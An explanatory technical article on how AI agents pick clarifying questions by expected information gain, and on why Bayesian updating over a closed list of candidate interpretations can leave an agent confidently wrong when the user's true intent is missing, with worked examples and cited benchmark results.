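# When the user's real intent is not among an agent's candidate interpretations

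## How an agent chooses a clarifying question by expected information gain

A clarifying question is one that an AI agent asks a user before acting on a request with more than one plausible meaning. Agents built on language models now change files, place orders and edit code for people, and some of those actions are hard to undo, so a wrong guess about a request can do harm. But each question takes the user's time. One family of methods treats the choice of question as a statistical problem. The agent lists several things the user might mean, gives each a probability, and asks the question whose answer it expects to narrow the list most, as measured by expected information gain (EIG). The method can go wrong when the list leaves out what the user wants.

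Suppose a user types "Clean up the reports folder", and a language model, prompted for possible meanings, produces four:

- A: delete duplicate reports
- B: delete reports over a year old
- C: sort the reports into folders by year
- D: rename the reports to one pattern

Each of these four is a reading, or candidate interpretation of what the user wants. Research papers usually call a reading a hypothesis, and the four together are the agent's hypothesis set. The true intent is what the user actually wants, whether or not it is among the four.

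### Weighing the readings and predicting the answers

Before asking a question, the agent needs a probability for each reading. This starting distribution is called the prior, and in the reports folder example it is 1/4 for each reading. To set the prior, the system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose five readings and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, then rescales the scores to sum to one. The system in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every reading the same weight, a choice supported by an experiment with an animal guessing game. At each turn, the agent listed 20 candidate animals and used them to choose among five possible questions. It did markedly better with equal weights than with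 weights taken from the language model's own probabilities, which favoured some animals for reasons unrelated to the right answer.

The model then proposes some questions. For each one, the agent needs an answer model, which estimates how a user with a given reading in mind would reply. Statisticians call this estimate the likelihood. The answer model can be just a prompt. The one in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) presents a question and a list of hypotheses, and for each hypothesis tells the model to "assume it is the truth about this user" and write the likely reply. In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) instead have the model give a numerical probability for each possible answer. When the readings are computer programs, the agent doesn't have to estimate the reply. Kobalczyk and colleagues run each candidate program on a test input and record the output.

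For the reports folder, take two questions and an answer model with no doubt in it.

| Reading | Prior | "Should any files be deleted?" | "Should files be moved into new folders?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete duplicates | 1/4 | yes | no |
| B: delete reports over a year old | 1/4 | yes | no |
| C: sort into folders by year | 1/4 | no | yes |
| D: rename to one pattern | 1/4 | no | no |

### Scoring a question

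The agent measures its uncertainty by entropy. If R stands for the unknown reading and P(r) for the probability of a particular reading r, then

H(R) = −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r), summed over the readings.

The logarithm to base 2 gives the result in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely readings have 2 bits of uncertainty, two have 1 bit, and a single certain reading has none.

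A question's EIG is the average fall in this entropy that the agent predicts from asking it:

EIG(q) = H(R) − Σ P(y | q) H(R | q, y), summed over the possible answers y.

Here P(y | q) is the probability of hearing answer y to question q. The agent computes it by averaging the answer model over the readings, weighting each by its current probability. H(R | q, y) is the entropy that remains after the answer. The agent averages this entropy over the possible answers because it has to choose its question before it knows the reply.

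The deletion question splits the four readings two and two. Either answer leaves two equally likely readings, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question scores 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The folder question splits them one and three. The answer is yes with probability 1/4, which leaves only C and no uncertainty. It is no with probability 3/4, which leaves three equally likely readings and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the question scores 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. The agent asks the deletion question because it scores higher.

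The gap of 0.19 bits corresponds to a difference in how many questions the agent needs. If it asks about deletion first, it always identifies one of the four readings in two questions. If it asks about the folder first and then, if needed, about deletion, it takes one question when C is right, two when D is right, and three when A or B is right, for an average of 2.25.

There is a second way to compute the same number, and it is often the easier one:

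EIG(q) = H(Y | q) − Σ P(r) H(Y | q, r), summed over the readings.

Y is the answer the agent has not yet heard. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about that answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew the reading. In the table, every reading fixes the answer, so the second term is zero and the score is the entropy of the answer, which is 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely and 0.81 bits when one of them has a one-in-four chance. Kobalczyk and colleagues show that when answers are truthful, the reading fully determines the answer, and all readings are equally likely, the best yes/no question cuts the list of readings in half.

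The second term matters once answers are less certain. If the agent asks "Is this folder important to you?", the answer model might give even odds of yes under all four readings. The answer is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the first term is 1 bit. Knowing the reading would not make the answer more predictable, so the second term is also 1 bit and the EIG is zero. An agent that looked only for unpredictable answers would rate this question as highly as the one about deletion, which is why Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, advise keeping both terms.

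A question with more than two possible answers can score even higher. "Do you mean A, B, C or D?" is worth the full 2 bits. Kobalczyk and colleagues argue against asking it as a general policy, because with a long list the user has to examine every candidate. They prefer questions with few possible answers that still divide the list evenly. Having few answers also makes EIG easier to calculate, and with a handful of readings and two answers it is a short sum. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that EIG is hard to estimate when outcomes are continuous or very numerous.

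### Updating and stopping

When the user replies, the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(r | q, y) = P(r) × P(y | q, r) / P(y | q).

After each answer, the agent multiplies each reading's old probability by the probability of the user's answer under that reading, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one. The resulting distribution, the posterior, becomes the prior for the next question. If the user answers no to the deletion question, A and B fall to zero, while C and D rise to 1/2 each. The questions' scores change too. The folder question, worth 0.81 bits at the start, is now worth 1 bit because it separates two equally likely readings.

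Users misread questions and give vague replies, so a cautious answer model includes some chance of error. Suppose it gives the answer in the table a probability of 0.9. The deletion question then yields only 0.53 bits in expectation, and a "no" leaves A and B at 0.05 each and C and D at 0.45 each. Later answers could still raise the probability of the deletion readings, A and B.

Arnould and colleagues tested how much this softness matters, using the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 in a game of 20 Questions with 111 possible items. A method that struck out readings after a single contrary answer, as *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does, succeeded in 60.4% of games. Arnould and colleagues' own method, which only lowers a reading's probability, succeeded in 82.9%. Most of that gain seems to come from the softer update rather than the rest of their design, since the strike-out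 method reached 90.1% once they softened its update and let it stop at 80% confidence. Conversations also became longer, averaging close to 13 turns instead of about 7.

Even a soft update can accumulate mistakes. *CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that helps people find half-remembered books, and compares ways of tracking what the user has told the system. When the system applied Bayes' rule turn by turn, the right book fell in the ranking as the questions went on, although the extra information should have helped. The paper attributes this to errors in single turns, such as an inaccurate answer or one the retrieval software misinterpreted, which were hard to correct in later turns. Some agents therefore only approximate the rule. In their question-answering experiments, for instance, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the model rescore every interpretation against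 the whole conversation after each reply.

An agent that asks questions and updates on the answers needs a rule for when to stop. The agent of Arnould and colleagues stops when one reading passes a confidence threshold, which they set at 0.8, or when it reaches a maximum number of questions. With the certain answer model in the table, one reply about deletion leaves the leading readings at 0.5, so the agent asks again. If that reply was no, either answer to the folder question raises C or D to probability 1, and the agent acts on that reading. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a different stopping rule as a baseline, in which the agent stops once the entropy of the whole list has fallen far enough.

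The basic procedure is greedy, scoring each question only by its next answer, but it can also look further ahead. Arnould and colleagues have their agent generate three candidate questions at each step, simulate the replies and follow-up questions two levels deep, and choose the first question with the largest expected drop in entropy over the whole exchange. The number of simulated exchanges grows exponentially with depth, so they keep the search shallow and store the predicted answers for reuse.

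### From experimental design to language-model agents

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's measure of information to judge scientific experiments by how much they could be expected to teach, given what the experimenter already believed. When an agent applies this criterion to a conversation, its question is the experiment and the user's reply is the data. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. According to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Bernardo gave the criterion a decision-theoretic justification only in 1979. Lindley's emphasis on knowledge still causes disagreement. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prefer to score a question by its value of information, which is how much its answer should improve the user's final result.

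The shopping assistant in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) treats products, such as brands of shampoo, as its hypotheses and picks questions by information gain, with a language model supplying the likelihoods. Other work uses information gain to train a model, so that it doesn't have to run the whole calculation in every conversation. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) measures how far several language models disagree about a request before and after a simulated clarification, and keeps the question that reduces the disagreement most as a training example. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for questions whose answers raise the probability it assigns to the user's goal, which is known during training. On simulated customer-service tasks, the trained questioner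 raised agents' success rate by 3.7% over no clarification and added 0.3 steps on average.

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) had a small Bayesian program play puzzles by asking the question with the highest expected information gain, then trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to copy the program's questions and running probabilities. In a word-guessing game, the model's average number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4. The skill did not carry over to a new kind of puzzle.

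### The assumption behind the scores

In that word game, the secret is always one of 40 words that the player can see, so a calculation over those 40 words covers every case. Arnould and colleagues acknowledge that their method also needs a defined set of hypotheses, though they say a language model could draw it up at the start of a conversation and revise it later. Rainforth and colleagues make the broader point that the effectiveness of experimental design depends on how well the model matches the process that produces the data.

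In the reports folder example, the table is the model. Its four probabilities sum to one, so any other intent has probability zero, and every predicted answer comes from a user who wants A, B, C or D. The scores of 1 bit and 0.81 bits therefore rest on the closed-world assumption that the true intent is one of the listed readings. They are correct if that assumption holds, but the calculation does not test it.

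## What it means for the true intent to be missing, and how often it is

The closed-world assumption fails when none of the listed readings is what the user wants. Suppose the person who typed "Clean up the reports folder" is about to send the reports to a client and wants the agent to remove leftover comments and tracked changes from them. Call this reading E. The agent's list has only A to D (delete duplicates, delete reports over a year old, sort into folders by year, rename to one pattern), so the true intent is missing.

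The true intent r* is missing when it is not in the hypothesis set H, written r* ∉ H. Its probability then starts at zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, no series of answers can raise it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) addresses this problem in a game of 20 Questions where the target can be any animal. A language model can't assign a probability to every animal, so it keeps a working list, and only animals on the list have a probability above zero. The model drops and adds animals once per turn, which the paper describes as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating.

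Whether a reading is on the list also depends on when two descriptions count as the same reading. One test is to compare their outcomes. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to database questions such as "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", where the price could apply to both kinds of business or only to the first. On the paper's example database, one reading returns two rows and the other returns six, so they count as different. When two readings return the same rows, the system drops one. By this test, the true intent is missing from the folder list if no listed reading would leave the folder as the user wants it. The result depends on the data. If the duplicates were exactly the reports over a year old, A and B would count as one reading.

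### M-closed and M-open problems

In *Bayesian Theory* (1994), the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith call a problem M-closed when the analyst believes that one of the models in the set being compared, M, is true, without knowing which. In an M-open problem, the analyst doesn't believe this and has no fuller model to fall back on. In a middle case, M-completed, the analyst has a fuller model but works with simpler stand-ins. A guessing game with a published list of items is M-closed. Requests to an agent are usually M-open, because users can want things that nobody wrote down in advance. Similarly, *GuessingGame* (2025) notes that methods based on information gain typically assume a fixed set of candidates, which fails in games where the object could be anything.

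The distinction changes the meaning of a posterior probability. In an M-closed problem, a posterior of 0.9 for D is the probability that the user wants D. In an M-open problem it is only the probability that the user wants D if the user wants one of A to D. To get from the second number to the first, the agent has to multiply by the chance that the list contains the true intent:

P(D | answers) = P(D | answers, r* ∈ H) × P(r* ∈ H | answers).

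An agent that makes the closed-world assumption sets the last factor to 1. If that factor were really 0.7, a confidence of 0.9 would fall to 0.63, below the 0.8 at which Arnould and colleagues' agent stops asking and acts.

### Four neighbouring problems

An agent can misjudge a request in other ways that look much the same from outside, and they call for different repairs.

The true intent may be on the list but have too little weight. Suppose the user wants the files renamed (D), and the agent has given D a prior of 0.02 and split the rest evenly among A, B and C. Its answer model gives each expected answer a probability of 0.9. The user truthfully says no to the deletion question and no to the folder question. The two answers multiply the odds of D by 9, from 1:49 to 9:49. If the agent then asks whether the file names should change, a yes multiplies the odds by 9 again. The probability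 of D is now 81/130, or about 0.62. Three answers were enough to correct the low prior on D, but no number of answers could do this for E, because E is not on the list.

An interpretation with low weight can be missing entirely when the agent builds its list by sampling. If a language model produces D with probability 0.02 on each draw, the chance that 20 independent draws all miss it is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to be heavily overconfident in a small number of hypotheses, even with careful prompts and a high temperature (a setting that makes output more random). Their agent therefore requests candidates in batches, with a prompt that encourages variety, and gives equal weight to those that fit the conversation so far.

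In other cases the true intent combines or refines listed readings. The user may want the duplicates deleted and the remaining reports sorted by year, which combines A and C, or a narrower version of A that keeps whichever copy has the latest edits. Both intents are missing by the outcome test, since no single entry produces the right folder. To cover the combination, the agent only needs to represent the listed readings differently. If it treats deleting duplicates, deleting old reports, sorting and renaming as four separate yes/no choices, it covers 2⁴ = 16 combinations instead of four. For the refinement, it only needs to ask which copy to keep. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues split intents this way for a simulated household assistant whose user has several preferences at once, such as non-dairy milk and drinks served first. Updating each component separately improved the results substantially.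 Splitting would not help with E, because none of the four choices concerns the text inside the documents.

A third possibility is that the true intent is on the list but the answer model wrongly predicts the user's reply. Suppose the user wants the duplicates gone (A) but considers moving them to the recycle bin milder than deletion. The agent asks "Should any files be deleted?" and the user sincerely says no. The answer model predicts a yes from anyone who wants A, so the agent lowers A's probability, perhaps to zero. Choudhury and colleagues call this misspecification too, because statisticians use the word for any model that leaves out the process behind the data. They tested it by having one language model ask the questions and a different one answer, and their method kept its advantage over simpler ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried simulated users who brushed off a fifth of the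 clarifying questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." The agent's model of the user didn't allow for such replies, but the agent still gave more correct answers than the alternatives when its first answer ended the conversation. Neither result is much evidence about missing intents. Rewording the question can restore A if the agent hasn't cut it to zero, but it can't restore a missing intent such as E.

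Finally, the user may not have formed an intent. Someone who knows only that the folder is a mess has no r* for the list to contain or omit. A question about deletion may then lead the user to decide, and a different first question might have led to a different decision. Experiments rarely include this case. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, for example, GPT-4 plays a patient or customer, and its prompt includes the disease or fault from the start.

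### Success rates with and without a supplied list

Much of the evidence on frequency is indirect. It comes from comparing an agent that is given every possible answer in advance with one that has to write its own list. Hu and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024 on two sets of medical diagnoses, DX (five diseases) and MedDG (15 diseases), and on FloDial, a troubleshooting task with 153 faults. The agent had five turns for a diagnosis and 20 for a fault. When it wrote its own list, it also revised it during the conversation. The table gives GPT-4's success rates with their method, which plans questions by information gain, and with plain prompting, in which the model just asks its next question.

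| Task | Their method, list supplied | Their method, own list | Plain prompting, list supplied | Plain prompting, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DX | 97.0% | 49.1% | 91.3% | 44.2% |
| MedDG | 88.0% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 45.7% |
| FloDial | 67.3% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 38.4% |

The main comparison also covered four other models, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, and all four did worse on all three tasks when they had to write their own lists.

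These results are for 2024 models, and the drop doesn't measure how often the true answer was missing, because a supplied list also shortens the search. With five diseases and five turns, an agent could name one disease per turn. The plain-prompting columns support this explanation. The agent in those columns keeps no explicit hypothesis set, yet the supplied list raised its score on DX by 47 points, almost the same as the 48 points for the agent that plans over a list.

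A supplied list also fixes the wording of the answer, so the agent doesn't lose a case by naming a fault differently or describing it too broadly. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (Chopra and Shah, 2025) helps to show how much a list helps beyond ensuring that the true fault is included. In its closed-set runs, the agent always planned over the complete list of faults, so the true one was never missing at the start. The only difference was whether the language model also saw the list at the beginning of the conversation. With Llama 3.3 70B and the method of Hu and colleagues, seeing the list raised success on FloDial from 34.64% to 60.78%. This 26-point gain is slightly larger than the 24 points GPT-4 lost on the same task when it had to write its own list.

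Chopra and Shah also repeated the open-set test, starting from five generated possibilities. Their best method reached 37.5% on DX and 28.75% on FloDial. They don't name the model behind those figures, so an exact comparison isn't possible. But when given the full list, the weakest of their three models reached 76.92% and 49.01% with the same method.

An agent's success rate is a lower bound on how often it came up with the right answer by the end of the conversation, because it can't give an answer it hasn't come up with. In the 20 Questions games of Choudhury and colleagues, the agent never saw the list of 100 targets. With GPT-4o, it still identified 93% of the animals, 86% of the celebrities and 64% of the targets in a broader set of things. Language models can evidently generate good candidates for a familiar category, but users' requests don't come from a category that is so easy to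 list.

### Counting the readings that a model recovers

Measuring directly how often the true intent is missing requires data in which people have written down the possible intents behind each request. The clearest recent figures concern text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in plain language into a database query. The AMBROSIA benchmark contains ambiguous questions with their annotated readings, along with unambiguous questions for comparison. Yin and colleagues ran several systems on 440 test questions, of which 131 were ambiguous, and checked which annotated readings each system recovered. The simplest system was Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted to generate multiple interpretations. The second, AIR, has one copy of the model propose a reading and another look for a competing one. It then runs the query for each reading and keeps both readings only if the results differ. The third, IntentRL,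 is a model trained on AMBROSIA.

| System, with the full database in view | Average share of readings recovered | Questions with at least one recovered | Questions with all recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 79.7% | 59.0% |
| AIR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.8% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| IntentRL | 85.4% | 88.6% | 82.3% |

Recall, the first column, comes closest to measuring how often the model's list includes the user's true intent. If each annotated reading is equally likely to be the user's, the prompted model's list would lack the true intent about 30% of the time. That figure includes coding errors as well as missing readings, because the benchmark compares query results and so counts a correct reading with faulty code as missing. Coding errors probably explain many of the 20% of questions on which the model recovered nothing, since most of the 440 questions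 have only one reading to find.

The difference between the last two columns is more telling, because it counts the questions where a system recovered some readings but missed others. These questions must all be ambiguous, since an unambiguous question has only one annotated reading. For the prompted model, they make up 79.7 − 59.0 = 20.7% of the 440 questions, or about 91, which is roughly 70% of the 131 ambiguous ones. The same calculation gives about 41% for AIR and 21% for IntentRL. Coding errors may also account for some of these cases, but the model had already written a working query for the same question and database. So a capable model with a simple prompt usually found one reading of an ambiguous question and missed another.

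On the ambiguous questions alone, Yin and colleagues also report a recall of 46.2% for a prompted model with 235 billion parameters, against 82.4% for IntentRL. Recall fell when a system saw only the structure of the database and not its contents, from 69.7% to 61.0% for the prompted model and from 85.4% to 69.1% for IntentRL. An agent that hasn't looked inside the reports folder similarly has little reason to think of tracked changes.

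*Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) has a language model list its default readings of a question, then trains a second model to add the missing ones. Its main measure is the share of questions for which the output contains every valid reading, which is stricter than the usual test of finding at least one.

Outside databases, researchers more often score the final answer than the list of readings, partly because reference readings may not exist. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that one of its two datasets, Abg-CoQA, has none. People instead judged whether each generated reading explained the answer attached to it, which does not test for readings left off the list. Human lists are also incomplete. *Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation* (2025) measures recall against human-written readings, but treats them as only an approximation of the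 truth and adds generated readings that pass a check.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with annotated meanings. They mainly measure how correct the agent's final answer is, and an agent can score well without narrowing down the user's intent. For the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite named actors from four versions of the film, Claude Haiku 4.5 covered the 1947 and 1994 versions, and GPT-5.4-mini gave only the 1947 one. If the user had the 1973 television film in mind, only Gemini's answer would have covered it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that their scoring favours long answers like Gemini's because it doesn't penalise length or irrelevant meanings.

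### Estimating what the generator has not yet produced

A developer who has no annotated intents can still learn something from the samples themselves. Suppose the agent asks a language model for a reading of the folder request 20 separate times and groups the replies by meaning. The groups have 9, 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 members. Three readings turned up only once, which suggests that further draws would bring more new ones. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this into a number. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of everything not yet seen, as

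missing mass ≈ n₁ / n,

where n is the number of samples and n₁ is the number of groups with a single member. Here it is 3/20 = 0.15, so the next draw has about a 15% chance of producing a new reading.

The reasoning is simple. Set aside one of the 20 samples and check whether the other 19 include its meaning. Doing this for each sample in turn gives three failures in 20 trials, one for each single-member group. If pᵢ is the probability that the model produces reading i on any draw, the expected value of n₁/n is

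Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, summed over all readings the model can produce.

This is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, since each term is the probability that the first n − 1 draws miss reading i and the next draw produces it.

The estimate depends on how the developer groups the samples. If two of the single replies mean the same thing, only one single-member group remains and the estimate falls to 1/20 = 0.05. The draws also have to be independent, which rules out a list like the one Choudhury and colleagues use, where the model writes candidates in varied batches and the agent removes duplicates. Removing duplicates also discards the counts the estimate needs.

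More seriously, Good-Turing estimates what the generator would still produce, not what users want. Let Q(r) be the probability that the language model generates reading r, and P(r) the probability that a user who types this request means r. The method estimates the total Q of the unlisted readings, but the agent needs their total P. If the model never generates the tracked-changes reading, E, then Q(E) is zero and E adds nothing to the estimate, even if a third of users who type the request mean it. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse because it concentrates the samples on fewer readings without changing what users want. If all 20 samples are "delete duplicates", the estimate is zero. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep sampling, but a low one doesn't show that the list is complete.

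### Calibrating on what users turned out to want

To estimate P, a developer needs records of what users meant. Conformal prediction methods use such records to decide how large a set of candidates must be to contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach et al., 2023) applies these methods to generated text by calibrating one rule for when to stop sampling and another for discarding poor or repeated samples.

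In a simplified version for readings, the developer collects 99 past requests whose users confirmed what they wanted. For each request, the language model generates readings until the confirmed intent appears, and the developer records the number of draws. To cover 90% of new requests, the developer sorts the 99 counts from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that count is 12, the agent draws 12 readings for every new request, and its list will contain the true intent at least 90% of the time.

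This procedure can reveal the gap that Good-Turing can't detect. Suppose the model never produces the confirmed intent for 15 of the 99 requests, however long it samples. Only 84 counts are finite, so there is no finite 90th count, and no amount of sampling will reach 90% coverage. The guarantee holds only if new requests come from the same mix as the old ones. The coverage rate is also an average over all requests, so it can be much lower for unusual ones.

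The guarantee also depends on which candidates the method considers. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to chatbots that handle a fixed list of intents. The method scores every intent on the list with a classifier and uses past labelled messages to choose a cut-off that the true intent passes at the required rate. If one intent passes, the chatbot acts on it. If two to seven pass, it asks the user to choose among them, and if more than seven pass, it asks the user to rephrase. On a banking dataset with 77 intents and a target of 97%, the true intent passed the cut-off 98% of the time, and clarifying questions offered 2.84 options on average.

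The calculation assumes that every message has one of the labels. A banking customer who wants something outside the 77 intents will never find it among the options, whatever the cut-off. KnowNo, a method for robots that ask for help, calibrates over generated options and adds one for "not listed". Den Hengst and colleagues tried to detect off-list requests by treating any set of more than seven intents as a sign of one. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither, was 0.07 on a dataset with 150 intents and 0.76 on the banking data. Tuning the error rate and the size limit raised the scores to 0.91 and 0.90, but this required examples of off-list messages, and the tuned settings would produce more and longer clarifying questions in ordinary conversations.

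## How truthful answers lead to a confident wrong interpretation

A different user types "Clean up the reports folder". This user is about to share the reports outside the company and wants the agent to remove client names first, which is reading F. F is not on the agent's list, which still holds A to D (delete duplicates, delete reports over a year old, sort into folders by year, rename to one pattern), each with a prior of 1/4. The answer model includes no uncertainty about how a user with a given intent would answer. The agent asks about deletion and then about folders.

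| Stage of the conversation | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| "Should any files be deleted?" answered no | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| "Should files be moved into new folders?" answered no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

Both answers are true because the user wants to keep every report and leave it where it is. But they leave the agent certain that the user wants the files renamed. No further question can score above zero when entropy is zero, so the agent stops asking and renames the files, leaving the client names in the documents.

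The agent cannot detect the error from its own figures. Each question had an EIG of 1 bit, and each answer lowered the entropy by exactly 1 bit. The table would be the same whether the user wanted D or wanted to remove tracked changes (E).

### Where the certainty comes from

Bayes' rule compares listed readings with each other. For any two of them, r and s, it says that

P(r | y) / P(s | y) = P(r) / P(s) × P(y | r) / P(y | s).

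This formula does not include F. The two answers do show that D fits the conversation better than A, B or C.

Normalisation then makes the agent certain of D, even though the answers show only that D fits better than A, B and C. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the two answers gives zero for A, B and C, and 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 1/4 for D. The total has fallen from 1 to 1/4, so dividing by it raises D from 1/4 to 1. D gets all the weight that A, B and C lost, and F gets none because its prior was zero. A robot that infers a person's goal from a push on its arm can go wrong in the same way.

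An agent that also has F on its list might give F a prior of 0.3 and A to D 0.175 each. Only D and F predict two noes, so after the answers F rises to 0.3/0.475 = 0.63 and D to 0.175/0.475 = 0.37. The probability that one of A to D is right therefore drops from 0.7 to 0.37. The same answers make the agent without F certain of D, even though they make it less likely that its list contains the true intent.

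Low entropy thus means that the probability has gathered on one listed reading, whether or not that reading is right.

A less certain answer model only delays the error. If the agent gives each predicted answer a probability of 0.9, two "no" answers leave D at 0.75 and the others at about 0.08 each. One more truthful "no", to a reworded question about deletion, raises D to 0.88, above the 0.8 threshold at which Arnould and colleagues' agent acts.

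### What happens as the answers accumulate

Statisticians have a general result about this. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where beliefs end up when no candidate is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth, and worked out how fast. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(y) is the probability that the user really gives answer y, and pᵣ(y) is the probability that the answer model predicts under reading r, then

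KL(p ‖ pᵣ) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / pᵣ(y)], summed over the possible answers.

The divergence is zero when the reading assigns each of the user's answers its true probability, and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the user sometimes gives an answer that the reading rules out.

This quantity comes straight out of Bayes' rule. Each answer y adds log₂ [pᵣ(y) / pₛ(y)] to the logarithm of the odds of r against s. Over many independent answers, the average addition approaches

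KL(p ‖ pₛ) − KL(p ‖ pᵣ).

If r is closer to the truth than s, this number is positive and the odds in favour of r grow exponentially. The growth rate depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so the posterior converges on the closer reading even when both are far from the truth.

Kleijn and van der Vaart assume that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, that the smallest divergence is finite, that the prior puts enough weight near the closest candidate, and that the set of candidates is not too complex. With a short list of candidates, the conditions on the prior and on complexity reduce to giving the closest one a probability above zero. The assumption about the observations fits conversation less well, because an agent asks different questions and chooses each one based on earlier answers. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior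 Concentration in Misspecified Models*, offer a preliminary extension to independent observations with different distributions. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, analyse a learner whose actions affect what it observes, and note that its actions sometimes never converge.

In this example, the agent asks the same three questions each round in new wordings, and the answers are independent. Each round counts as one observation. The user still wants F. Some file names contain a client's name, so the user's answer to the question about file names depends on the wording and is yes 60% of the time. The table gives the probability of a yes.

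| Question | The user's real answers | Predicted under A or B | Predicted under C | Predicted under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should any files be deleted?" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Should files be moved into new folders?" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Should the file names change?" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Divergence from the real answers, per round | | 3.62 bits | 3.62 bits | 0.45 bits |

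D is closer than any other reading by 3.17 bits a round, so in a typical conversation each round multiplies the odds of D against each rival by about 9 (2^3.17). The odds are 9 to 1 after one round, 81 to 1 after two and 729 to 1 after three. The probability of D rises from 0.25 to 0.75, 0.96 and then 0.996, even though D still mispredicts the answers about file names as badly as it did at the start.

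The agent's confidence in a reading can also be unstable. If client names appear only inside the documents, the user will usually say no to the question about file names as well. If the chance of a yes to that question is 0.1, each of the four readings is wrong about exactly one question, so all four are 2.54 bits from the truth. Berk showed by example that when more than one candidate remains in the limit, the posterior need not converge. Here, three truthful "no" answers leave every reading at 1/4, its starting value. But if the user misreads the question about file names and says yes, D rises to 0.96, and a mistaken answer to another question in a later round can undo that.

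The agent also can't rely on the spread of its posterior as a margin of error. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* shows that, for a broad class of misspecified parametric models, Bayesian credible sets are not valid confidence sets. A range that holds 95% of the posterior probability need not capture its target 95% of the time.

One possible repair is to trust the answer model less. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) plan for the worst case among models close to the assumed one. The resulting update raises each likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, the odds in the table grow threefold per round instead of ninefold, and D reaches 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 after one, two and three rounds. F stays at zero throughout, so the agent still makes the same mistake but takes twice as many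 rounds to make it.

### Whether the closest reading is good enough

A defender of the method could point out that every model is an approximation, and the closest available interpretation does sometimes serve the user well enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which an analyst fits a curve to noisy data and wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Given enough data, the analyst still recovers the right curve, which is the part they wanted. An agent can be lucky in the same way. If the user wants to remove the duplicates but keep whichever copy has the latest edits, acting on A does much of what the user wants.

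The divergence compares predicted answers, but the user cares about the state of the folder. In the two-question conversation at the start of this section, D predicts this user's answers perfectly, so its divergence is zero, the best possible score, even though acting on D would do nothing the user wants.

A reading with a worse score can even be more useful. If only the 2023 reports mention clients by name, sorting by year (C) would gather them in one folder, which the user could hold back while sharing the rest. But the user wasn't thinking of folders and truthfully said no when asked about them, so the agent eliminated C and kept D. The answers would have been a better guide if the agent had asked whether anything inside the documents should change, so which reading scores best depends partly on which questions the agent asks.

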